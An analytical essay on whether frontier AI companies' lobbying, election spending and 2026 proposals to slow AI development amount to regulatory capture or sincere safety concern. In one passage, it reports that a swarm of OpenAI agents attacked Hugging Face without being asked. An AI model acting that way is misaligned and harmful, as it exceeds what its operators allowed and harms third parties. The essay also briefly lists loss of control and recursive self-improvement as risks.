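In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months earlier and was ahead of its competitors, so waiting for a licence would have hurt them more. Altman added that the rules should not hold back smaller-scale work by small companies, researchers or open-source developers. An executive who wanted to keep out all newcomers would probably not have asked for this exemption, but few of the developers it covered threatened OpenAI at the time.

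A month later TIME magazine published documents from OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels. The European Union was drafting its AI Act, which places strict duties on systems it classes as high-risk. In September 2022 OpenAI had argued that GPT-3, which it was then selling, was not a high-risk system in itself, even though customers could use it in high-risk ways. The company told TIME that officials had asked for its views. An honest person could believe both that GPT-3 was fairly harmless and that much more powerful models would need a licence. But OpenAI's argument would also have shifted duties from OpenAI to its customers, a form of weak regulation that experts described to Wei and colleagues.

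Altman's later change of mind is more revealing. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies release powerful models. By then the evidence of danger had grown. OpenAI had reported in February that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI's competitors had also caught up, and the new administration disliked regulation. Altman's change of position suited the company's circumstances but went against its own evidence, as one would expect of an opportunist. A sincere executive, however, might also have concluded that licences would mainly help China.

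Anthropic's Dario Amodei testified in July 2023 to the same subcommittee as Altman. He warned that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. He asked Congress to secure the supply of advanced chips, require companies to pass outside tests before releasing powerful new models, and fund research on better tests. Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI, so a fixed testing cost would have burdened it more. But it specialised in such tests and would probably have passed them more easily than most companies.

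### Two California bills

In 2024 the companies took positions on a specific bill, California's SB 1047. It would have required developers of very expensive models to test them for catastrophic dangers and take reasonable care to prevent them. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government, and Google and Meta also opposed it. Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models, and liability for what other people did with them would have been a serious problem. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building models large enough to fall under the bill, said California should probably pass it.

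Anthropic offered to support the bill only if legislators changed it. It asked them to drop a planned new regulatory body and most powers to punish companies before any harm occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain of this. Amodei had asked Congress a year earlier to make tests mandatory. In his response to the bill, quoted in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025), he argued that the "nascency" of the science of AI testing "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

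Anthropic had weakened the bill for every developer it covered, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to burden rivals with strict regulation. A wish for lighter duties or a sincere belief that the original bill was premature could explain it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, mostly requires disclosure. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to him suggesting that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed both, so under this proposal neither would have had to do further work to meet its state duties. Anthropic still endorsed the bill, three weeks before Newsom signed it.

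Meta lobbied against SB 53 but called it a positive step once it became law, much as the Chicago meat packers had come to support inspection. The Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, trade groups that Google supports, also opposed the bill. In October Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small group that had campaigned for the bill, revealed that OpenAI had subpoenaed him for his private messages about it. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know who was funding groups that had sided with Musk in his lawsuit against the company. Whatever OpenAI's reason, small groups now have to consider the cost of a subpoena when they support the next bill.

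Anthropic gave up little by endorsing SB 53, because it already published a safety framework and test results. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may try to burden competitors by supporting rules that copy their own practices. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had also published frameworks by the time Anthropic endorsed the bill, so Anthropic could gain little advantage over them.

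### Preemption and the quarrel with David Sacks

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, with no federal standard to replace them. OpenAI and Google had asked the White House in March for federal rules that would override state ones. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging the Senate to accept the moratorium. Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed it in the New York Times as too blunt for a technology that was changing quickly, and proposed a national transparency standard. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Supporters tried again that autumn and failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

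The moratorium would have weakened the rules for everyone instead of creating a moat. Anthropic would have saved money too, so opposing the moratorium went against its immediate interest.

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who runs its policy work, published an essay about his fear of the systems his company was building. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, replied that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack perplexing and that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects. Amodei responded more fully a week later, writing that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53's revenue threshold exempted them from the law's heaviest duties.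 Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

Sacks's account of the state bills does not fit what happened. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 months before Anthropic took a position on it, and Anthropic's first request was to soften it. A company that wanted to shut out startups would not have suggested exempting them. But the exemption is weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives than Amodei implied. Anthropic has a commercial reason to protect startups that buy Claude, and its most serious American competitors are far too large to qualify for the exemption.

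| Company | Public position | Lobbying position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For licences in 2023; against approval before release in 2025; for regulation again in 2026 | Lighter duties in the EU; against SB 1047; alternatives to SB 53; federal rules in place of state ones | Licences would have slowed challengers in 2023; a single light rule would cut its own costs |
| Anthropic | For mandatory tests in 2023, disclosure in 2025 and powers to block releases in 2026 | Softened SB 1047, then gave it guarded support; endorsed SB 53; opposed the moratorium | Already does much of what the laws require; sells to cautious customers; gains from limits on Chinese rivals |
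| Google | AI needs regulation, but not rules that impede innovation | Against SB 1047; for preemption; trade groups opposed SB 53 | Can afford compliance, but uses AI in so many products that every new duty is expensive |
| Meta | Open models benefit everyone; SB 53 a positive step once signed | Against SB 1047 and SB 53; for the moratorium; refused to sign the EU code | Cannot recall or monitor models whose weights it has published |
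| xAI | Musk has warned about AI for years and backed SB 1047 | Signed only the safety chapter of the EU code; sued California over a law on disclosing training data | Late entrant that gains if the leaders slow down |

The lobbying column contains only what companies disclosed or reporters found out. Wei and colleagues cite press reports that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private. Their interviewees said that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI and that large members have the most control over the associations.

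### The promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped the promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, and would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Some of the safeguards it had promised for future models had also turned out to be very hard for a single company to achieve. Anthropic replaced the pledge with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

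Withdrawing the pledge does count against Anthropic, but a sincere firm in a race might have done the same. It is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed to critics, who thought the company had kept its promise only while doing so required no sacrifice. If 60% of sincere firms and 90% of opportunists would have withdrawn such a pledge under the same pressure, an observer who had thought Anthropic equally likely to be either would lower the probability that it is sincere from 50% to 40%.

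The change does more to weaken the evidence the pledge once provided. A promise is a credible signal only if breaking it has serious consequences for whoever made it, and Anthropic broke this one by publishing a new document. Anyone who trusted the company more in 2023 because of the pledge should now withdraw most of that added trust. OpenAI had reserved a similar option in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

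Anthropic's argument supports its case for legislation. If a company would lose too much by stopping alone, the obvious remedy is a rule that stops everyone. Amodei asked for such a rule later that year, though it would also suit a company in the lead.

### Money for the 2026 elections

The dispute over state laws also spread to congressional elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that the network raised more than $125 million in 2025 and supported candidates who wanted a national framework instead of rules that differ by state. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) lists the largest donors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,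 and his wife gave $25 million between them. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025.

Public First Action, a nonprofit with affiliated super PACs, was on the other side. It opposes federal efforts to override state AI laws, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026). Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July.

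In April, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had forbidden Public First Action to spend the company's gift on election advertising. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Journalists had assumed that the gift would pay for election advertising. For two months, Public First Action had appeared to have more money for elections than it did, which probably helped it attract other donors and reassure nervous politicians.

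The restriction may also have mattered less than it seems. Under the usual reading of the tax rules, a nonprofit of this kind has to spend less than half its money on elections, so each dollar Anthropic gave for public education let the nonprofit spend nearly a dollar more from other donors on elections. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money directly to a super PAC on the same side, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. Several employees together gave another $2.15 million in one quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

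The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, OpenAI employees were so angry about the campaign that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million.

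In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future supported won (85%), as did 10 of Public First's 17 (59%), by the same article's count, with two races still undecided. Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million. The difference in win rates mostly reflects whom each group chose to support, because Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. Several of its riskier picks lost, including its candidate in South Carolina's Senate race, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

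Backing a winning candidate did not guarantee that candidate's support either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but came out in favour of state AI regulation that the group's funders opposed. Still, the group may not need many loyal members of Congress. A federal bill has to pass both houses and escape a veto, so a determined minority can block or weaken it much more easily than a majority can pass it.

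Others in the industry spent more, for less specific purposes. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans. Musk spent more than $445 million, but on a Republican campaign so broad that the spending is little evidence of xAI's view of safety rules. In the states, where legislators were writing most of the AI laws, Meta set up its own political committees for elections and gave them tens of millions of dollars.

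Anthropic's gifts were small relative to its resources. On the day of the first gift, it announced that it had raised $30 billion from investors, and the two gifts together come to 0.13% of that sum. The political risk was probably a bigger sacrifice. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the second gift could reignite the company's feud with the White House. The government had already briefly shut down two of Anthropic's models, and the military had labelled the company a security risk. A firm that only wanted favours from this administration would have supported the other side.

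Even this evidence has limits. Relations were already bad, so there was less goodwill to lose. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, was meanwhile donating to Republican causes (Shultz 2026, *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*). By election day, two-thirds of voters told pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good, which made support for regulation much more popular than it had been in February.

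### How companies influence the people who write the rules

Election spending was only a minor concern among the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024. Four of the 17 interviews identified donations and gifts as an important channel of influence, and one more expert expected them to become one. Far more pointed to companies' influence over which problems policymakers discuss:

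| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and events | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing what information officials receive | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

A company sets the agenda when, for instance, it persuades officials that regulation would mean losing a race with China, or offers its own safety policy as the model for a law. Only three interviewees discussed using regulation against competitors. One thought that companies were not yet seeking moats because they had not commercialised their products, a reason that clearly no longer applied by 2026. Another thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

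Safety work can itself keep regulation away. Yew and Judge borrow a distinction from legal scholar Tim Wu's work on file-sharing software, between technologies that help a company avoid an existing law and those that help it influence the next one. As an example of avoidance, they describe companies that use encryption or synthetic (computer-generated) data to move their activities outside privacy law. Google told European officials that the AI Act should prioritize privacy-enhancing technologies, which would make it difficult to give regulators direct access to datasets. Yew and Judge argue that companies also influence future law through their tests and voluntary commitments, which make the companies look like the natural authority on safety and make self-regulation look sufficient.

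They do not claim that the technologies protect no one, and their argument does not depend on executives being insincere. An engineer may develop a good test for dangerous models, and a lobbyist may then cite it as a reason to postpone legislation. A legislature that had relied on Anthropic's pledge instead of passing a law would have been left with nothing when the company withdrew it. But a law can also build on voluntary work. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes a company's own promises legally binding.

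The philosopher Thomas Metcalf is more worried about the laws themselves. In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), he lists conditions that make an area of regulation prone to capture and argues that AI safety meets nearly all of them. Very few people understand frontier models well, most of them work for a handful of rich companies, and the public cannot easily check whether a technical standard makes anyone safer. Metcalf treats this as a reason against safety regulation that other reasons may outweigh. He identifies a risk but does not show that any particular rule has been captured. The same conditions also make it easy for companies to weaken a rule, which can be a reason for stronger safeguards as well as for fewer laws.

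*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 249 instances of capture in 100 news articles. Most often, companies shaped the public story about AI or got around the law. Reporters cover scandals more than ordinary meetings, so the count cannot show how common either practice is. Few of the instances are likely to meet the standard of proof that Carpenter and Moss proposed.

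Written comments to federal agencies give a less selective view of what companies put on the record. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract and classify the sources cited in them. Comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming officials with technical material.

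Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as individual companies. Tran and colleagues suspect that companies leave the formal case to their associations. They found little evidence that public comments alone let industry capture regulators by controlling the information regulators receive, and they point out that companies calling for "evidence-based policymaking" supplied little evidence.

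The result is reassuring about only one channel. If only the developer has tested its newest model, it can tell officials what it found without citing anyone, and a count of citations would miss this. The study also measured what commenters submitted, not what agencies did with it. The private meetings that worried Wei's interviewees leave no comparable record.

### Judging each company

Meta has mostly tried to weaken the rules, and has done so fairly openly. Its objections to SB 1047 match its interest in publishing model weights so closely that they are not independent evidence that it acted on principle. The objections may still be sincere, since many researchers with nothing to sell also want open models. Meta does not appear to be building a regulatory moat, because it has opposed nearly every rule that could have become one.

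Google looks similar but has been quieter, leaving some of the opposition to trade associations. Its large legal staff could handle fixed compliance costs more easily than almost anyone's, so under the theory of raising rivals' costs, we would expect it to support regulation more than it has. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on it. That is weak evidence about its motives, but it supports the same conclusion as the lobbying.

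OpenAI's record is mixed and has changed over time. The licences Altman proposed in 2023 could have become a moat, and he dropped the idea after OpenAI's lead had shrunk. Since then the company has mostly pushed for rules that are lighter or more convenient for it. Brockman made his donations personally, and the protest by OpenAI's employees suggests that many people there disagree with them. Legislators can probably expect OpenAI to support a strict law only while doing so suits its business.

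Musk's support for SB 1047 is better evidence of sincerity than most statements in this dispute, because the bill would have covered his own company, xAI, and he had been warning about AI for a decade. But xAI trailed OpenAI, which Musk was suing, so he stood to gain from anything that slowed OpenAI down. His sincerity became harder to believe in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that its competitors usually publish. Even if Musk does fear AI, that did not ensure that his company took this ordinary precaution.

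Anthropic has the strongest case for sincerity of the five. It supported an exemption for small firms, opposed a moratorium that would have saved it money, and took a political side that made an enemy of the government. But none of these acts cost it much compared with its growth, and in 2024 it helped soften a bill of the kind it now wants. The accusation of moat-building fits best with two requests that Sacks did not mention. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) also asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips and for measures against distillation, the copying of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. These rules would raise Chinese competitors' costs and cost Anthropic almost nothing. There are serious security reasons for them, but a company in Anthropic's position that sought only commercial advantage would ask for the same rules.

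In the same announcement, Anthropic said transparency was insufficient and asked for government powers to slow or block dangerous models. One reason it gave was that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's demands became stricter as the evidence of danger grew, but its lead over competitors was also growing. The timing therefore cannot distinguish a safety motive from a commercial one, just as it could not for DuPont in 1986.

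## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI

In June 2026, Anthropic called for government powers to block dangerous models. That month Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should treat frontier models like airplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration tests and can ground. By the end of November he also wanted a legal limit on how fast companies could build these models, and critics had accused the industry's leaders of forming a cartel. Some of the proposals fit that accusation considerably better than others.

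### From testing models to limiting their speed

Under the June plan, an approved tester would examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the model, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release only if the model posed an unacceptable risk of one of these dangers, and the law would include protections against political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of the accompanying legislative framework, adds that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework.

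In September Amodei gave two reasons for going further. The first was that AI models were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to.

He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's, a step Anthropic promised to take whether or not others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, with help from their governments. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, he suggested checkpoints at defined levels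 of model capability, where a developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before going further.

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules the same month, Reuters reported. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

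In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic's lobbyists had been showing to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than a billion dollars of damage. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the judge would owe no deference to the department or to the outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

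On 30 November Amodei outlined a different law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

1. Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
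3. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators, an arrangement Amodei compares to bank supervision.
4. For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next generation, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and no company could train or deploy a model beyond a threshold without matching improvements in safety.

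A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and proof that safeguards are sufficient before a company passes each of a series of capability thresholds. They don't name a law, agency or penalty.

| Proposal | Legal force | Who is covered | State laws | Who could stop a model |
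|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | Federal law | Models above a compute threshold | Stay, unless the federal law is at least as strong | The government, for four dangers |
| White House Accord, September | Voluntary | Six signatory companies | Unaffected | Only the company itself |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Federal law | Frontier developers | Displaced on frontier safety | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
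| Amodei's outline, November | Federal law | Frontier companies | Stay, and may be stricter in most areas | Regulators |
| OpenAI's principles, November | Not specified | Every frontier developer | Not mentioned | Not specified |

### Who would pay for each clause

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, objected to Amodei's November essay within hours. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his argument that regulation for companies with large legal teams would let incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. A startup like his would probably be exempt. The companies at risk are those trying to become frontier developers, which would become subject to all five duties at once when they crossed the threshold. Amodei's outline doesn't phase the duties in, though a bill could.

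Some of those duties carry fixed costs, but a frontier developer could afford them. Ten embedded evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, or 1% of a company's $500 million annual revenue. Finding the evaluators could be harder, because licensed testing and embedded evaluation need the same rare skills, and Anthropic already works with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and with British and American government testers.

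The waiting period costs time, and the amount depends on how useful the new model is for research. Let $w$ be the length of the wait and $k$ the factor by which the new model speeds up research, compared with the tools the company may still use. The wait lengthens the development of the next model by

$$w\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right).$$

METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If a new model doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait delays the next model by 45 days, and a 60-day wait delays it by 30. The true delay would be shorter, because the company could keep using its previous model, which also speeds up research. But if a new model made research ten times as fast, a 90-day wait would delay the next one by 81 days. The rule therefore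 slows development a little now and would slow it much more if self-improvement accelerated sharply. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the reaction from running out of control.

Whether the wait protects the leader depends on which model Congress uses as the baseline for "much more capable." If the baseline is the best existing model from any company, only the leader has to wait, and its competitors catch up. The wait is a moat only if the baseline is the developer's own previous model, because a challenger would then have to wait even if its new model only matched the leader's. Anthropic's own trial wait applies to models that advance the frontier, which suggests that Amodei has the first baseline in mind, but a bill would have to specify this.

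Capability thresholds, like a common ceiling on compute, disadvantage challengers less than a limit on growth does. But they favour companies with many safety researchers, which can produce the required evidence sooner, so Anthropic would probably benefit. This advantage is easier to justify than most because competitors can overcome it by doing the safety work that the law is meant to encourage.

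The measure behind the thresholds matters too. OpenAI proposes perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th piece of a text before seeing it, its perplexity over $N$ pieces is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Perplexity doesn't depend on a company's size or revenue, which makes it attractive for a rule meant to be neutral. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A perplexity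 threshold could therefore miss a model like o1-mini, as SB 1047's compute threshold would have.

OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. If legislators adopted that code as the standard, OpenAI would already know its own results, while its competitors would have to redo their measurements. An independent body with its own unpublished test texts would remove most of this advantage.

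The power to block releases threatens developers of open-weight models more than the waiting period does. If testers examined closed models with their safety filters on, they would pass some models that they would have to fail if the weights were being published. That difference would reflect a real danger, because users can remove the safeguards from published weights. It would also protect Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, from some competition from free models.

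The November outline gives incumbents much less protection from state law and lawsuits than the October draft did. Amodei now wants federal law to be "primarily a floor", with states free to go further in most areas. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes him as saying that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. These positions address a September objection that a national pacing law might let companies escape stricter state rules and lawsuits. Keeping companies liable also avoids a shield that would have left exempt small developers more exposed to lawsuits than audited large ones.

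Anthropic had changed its position twice in five months. In June it had accepted preemption only in exchange for a strong federal law. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's author, pointed out that the October draft was weaker than the June framework and, by Anthropic's own standard, should not have overridden state law. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

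Hashim reads the October draft as a victory of business interests over safety. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI was milder at first, calling it "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. In a reaction collected in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock suggested that some of the weakness could have an honest reason, since a president who disliked a particular company could abuse an emergency power to shut down models. Anthropic had cause to worry about that, because the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

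Fear of the president explains why the October draft gave the decision to a judge, but not why it required no licence for evaluators or would have stopped state courts from suspending a model. Both clauses would have reduced the burden on every developer, so the draft looks far more like the result of influence to weaken the rules for the whole industry than an attempt to build a moat.

The return to a strict position also came at a convenient time. Mowshowitz thought the draft was an attempt to pass preemption during the last weeks of a Republican Congress. By 30 November Democrats had won the midterm elections and sweeping preemption had become much harder to pass, so a company that dropped the demand then gave up less than it would have in October.

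### Why critics call it a cartel

Amodei's critics can build a strong case from these facts. Anthropic is asking everyone to slow down, and as one of the leaders it would keep its place if they did. Amodei wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He asked for relief from antitrust law, and Anthropic sold shares to the public two months later. David Sacks added to the suspicion by challenging the company to slow down without asking for anything in return.

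The economic part of this argument is sound. Suppose two companies each spend 10 billion dollars a year on research, mainly to keep up with each other. If both cut their spending to 6 billion, neither falls behind and each saves 4 billion. Their customers wait longer for better models, and neither company has to cut prices to match a rival's new product. If only one of them slows down, it loses customers to the other, so each wants a binding agreement, even if it cares nothing about safety. Slowing down together restricts output in the economic sense, because part of what the companies sell is the rate at which their models improve.

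A company that fears an accident would want the same agreement as one seeking protection from competition, so we can't tell much about a company's motive from its support. The agreement's effect depends more on whether customers can switch to models outside it. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would make Chinese models a weaker alternative.

The US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price before a client chose an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether that was true, because Congress had decided in favour of competition and an industry that wanted an exception had to ask Congress for one. AI companies that privately agreed to train more slowly could expect the same ruling, however good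 their reasons.

AI companies may, however, lobby together for a law that slows them all. In a 1961 case about railroads that had campaigned jointly for laws against truckers, the Supreme Court held that antitrust law does not forbid competitors to seek legislation together, even if they want to hurt a rival. A company also does not break antitrust law merely by obeying a limit that Congress sets on the pace of AI development.

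Amodei's November outline raises a smaller antitrust problem than his September essay because it gives the decisions to a public agency. In September he wanted companies to agree on limits, and NDTV Profit reports that he suggested narrow antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety. OpenAI's proposal carries the greater risk of creating a cartel, because it relies on standards shared among companies and gives government no defined role. Even under that proposal, companies could agree to exchange test results or warn one another about an attack without restricting output. An antitrust exemption could cover those agreements and exclude any agreement on when to train the next model, which would restrict output.

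A slowdown that restricts output may still be worth having. Let $H$ be the harm from a catastrophe, $\Delta p$ the amount by which the slowdown lowers its probability, and $D$ the loss to the public from higher prices and later improvements. The slowdown is worthwhile if

$$\Delta p\cdot H > D.$$

If a catastrophe would cost 20 trillion dollars and the slowdown 200 billion, the slowdown has to lower the probability of catastrophe by more than one percentage point to be worth its cost. Nobody can measure this reduction, $\Delta p$, well. Amodei's argument that it is large depends on companies using the time to improve monitoring, alignment (the work of making models behave as their developers intend), tests, and methods for seeing what happens inside a model. If companies only saved money during the slowdown, $\Delta p$ would be near zero and the public would still lose 200 billion dollars.

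Developers outside the agreement can also shrink the benefit. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* warns that if only American companies paused, the danger might come from Chinese models instead. Suppose a slowdown lowers the risk from American models by two percentage points but raises the risk from others by one and a half. The net reduction is half a point, too little to justify the slowdown in the example. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a waiting period delayed each new generation by 45 days and Chinese developers did not slow down, four generations would use up a six-month lead.

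The share listing is weaker support for the charge than its timing suggests. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at an offer price of $83. They fell below that price the following week, then rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the essay, according to The Straits Times. Investors may have hoped that a speed limit would protect the company, as the cartel theory predicts. They may also have been relieved that the delay was only six weeks, or reacting to other news. One morning's rise, not adjusted for the rest of the market, doesn't show which explanation is right.

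If Anthropic wanted to use caution to sell shares, announcing it before the sale would have made more sense. The September essay, which promised embedded evaluators, fits that motive, but it was only from the November essay, after the sale, that new shareholders learned the next model would be late.

### What the companies gave up

Anthropic has partly met Sacks's challenge to slow down alone by postponing the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's claim that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also said that no security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

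An opportunist might have accepted some of this delay. Anthropic used the time partly to protect its model weights, its most valuable property, from theft. It says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, which any well-run company would want to do before training a more valuable model. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research continued. Outsiders cannot check whether the model would otherwise have been ready for training in November.

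But Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker, so Anthropic risked losing customers by waiting. If half of sincere companies and a quarter of opportunistic ones would have accepted the delay, Anthropic's acceptance would raise an observer's confidence in its sincerity from 50% to 67%. That is a real increase, but smaller than Amodei's phrase implies.

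Two other measures had a more visible cost for Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. This postponed some launches and presumably reduced sales. An opportunist might also have paused releases to avoid alarming the government again and risking another forced suspension.

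Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens it had already moved. They include several of the most senior people who had worked on making its models more capable. The move is probably the best evidence of sincerity among the company's recent acts, because these senior people are hard to spare when competing with other developers, and they would know if their new jobs involved no real safety work. But some of the work will also protect Anthropic's own property, so an opportunist would have moved some of the same staff.

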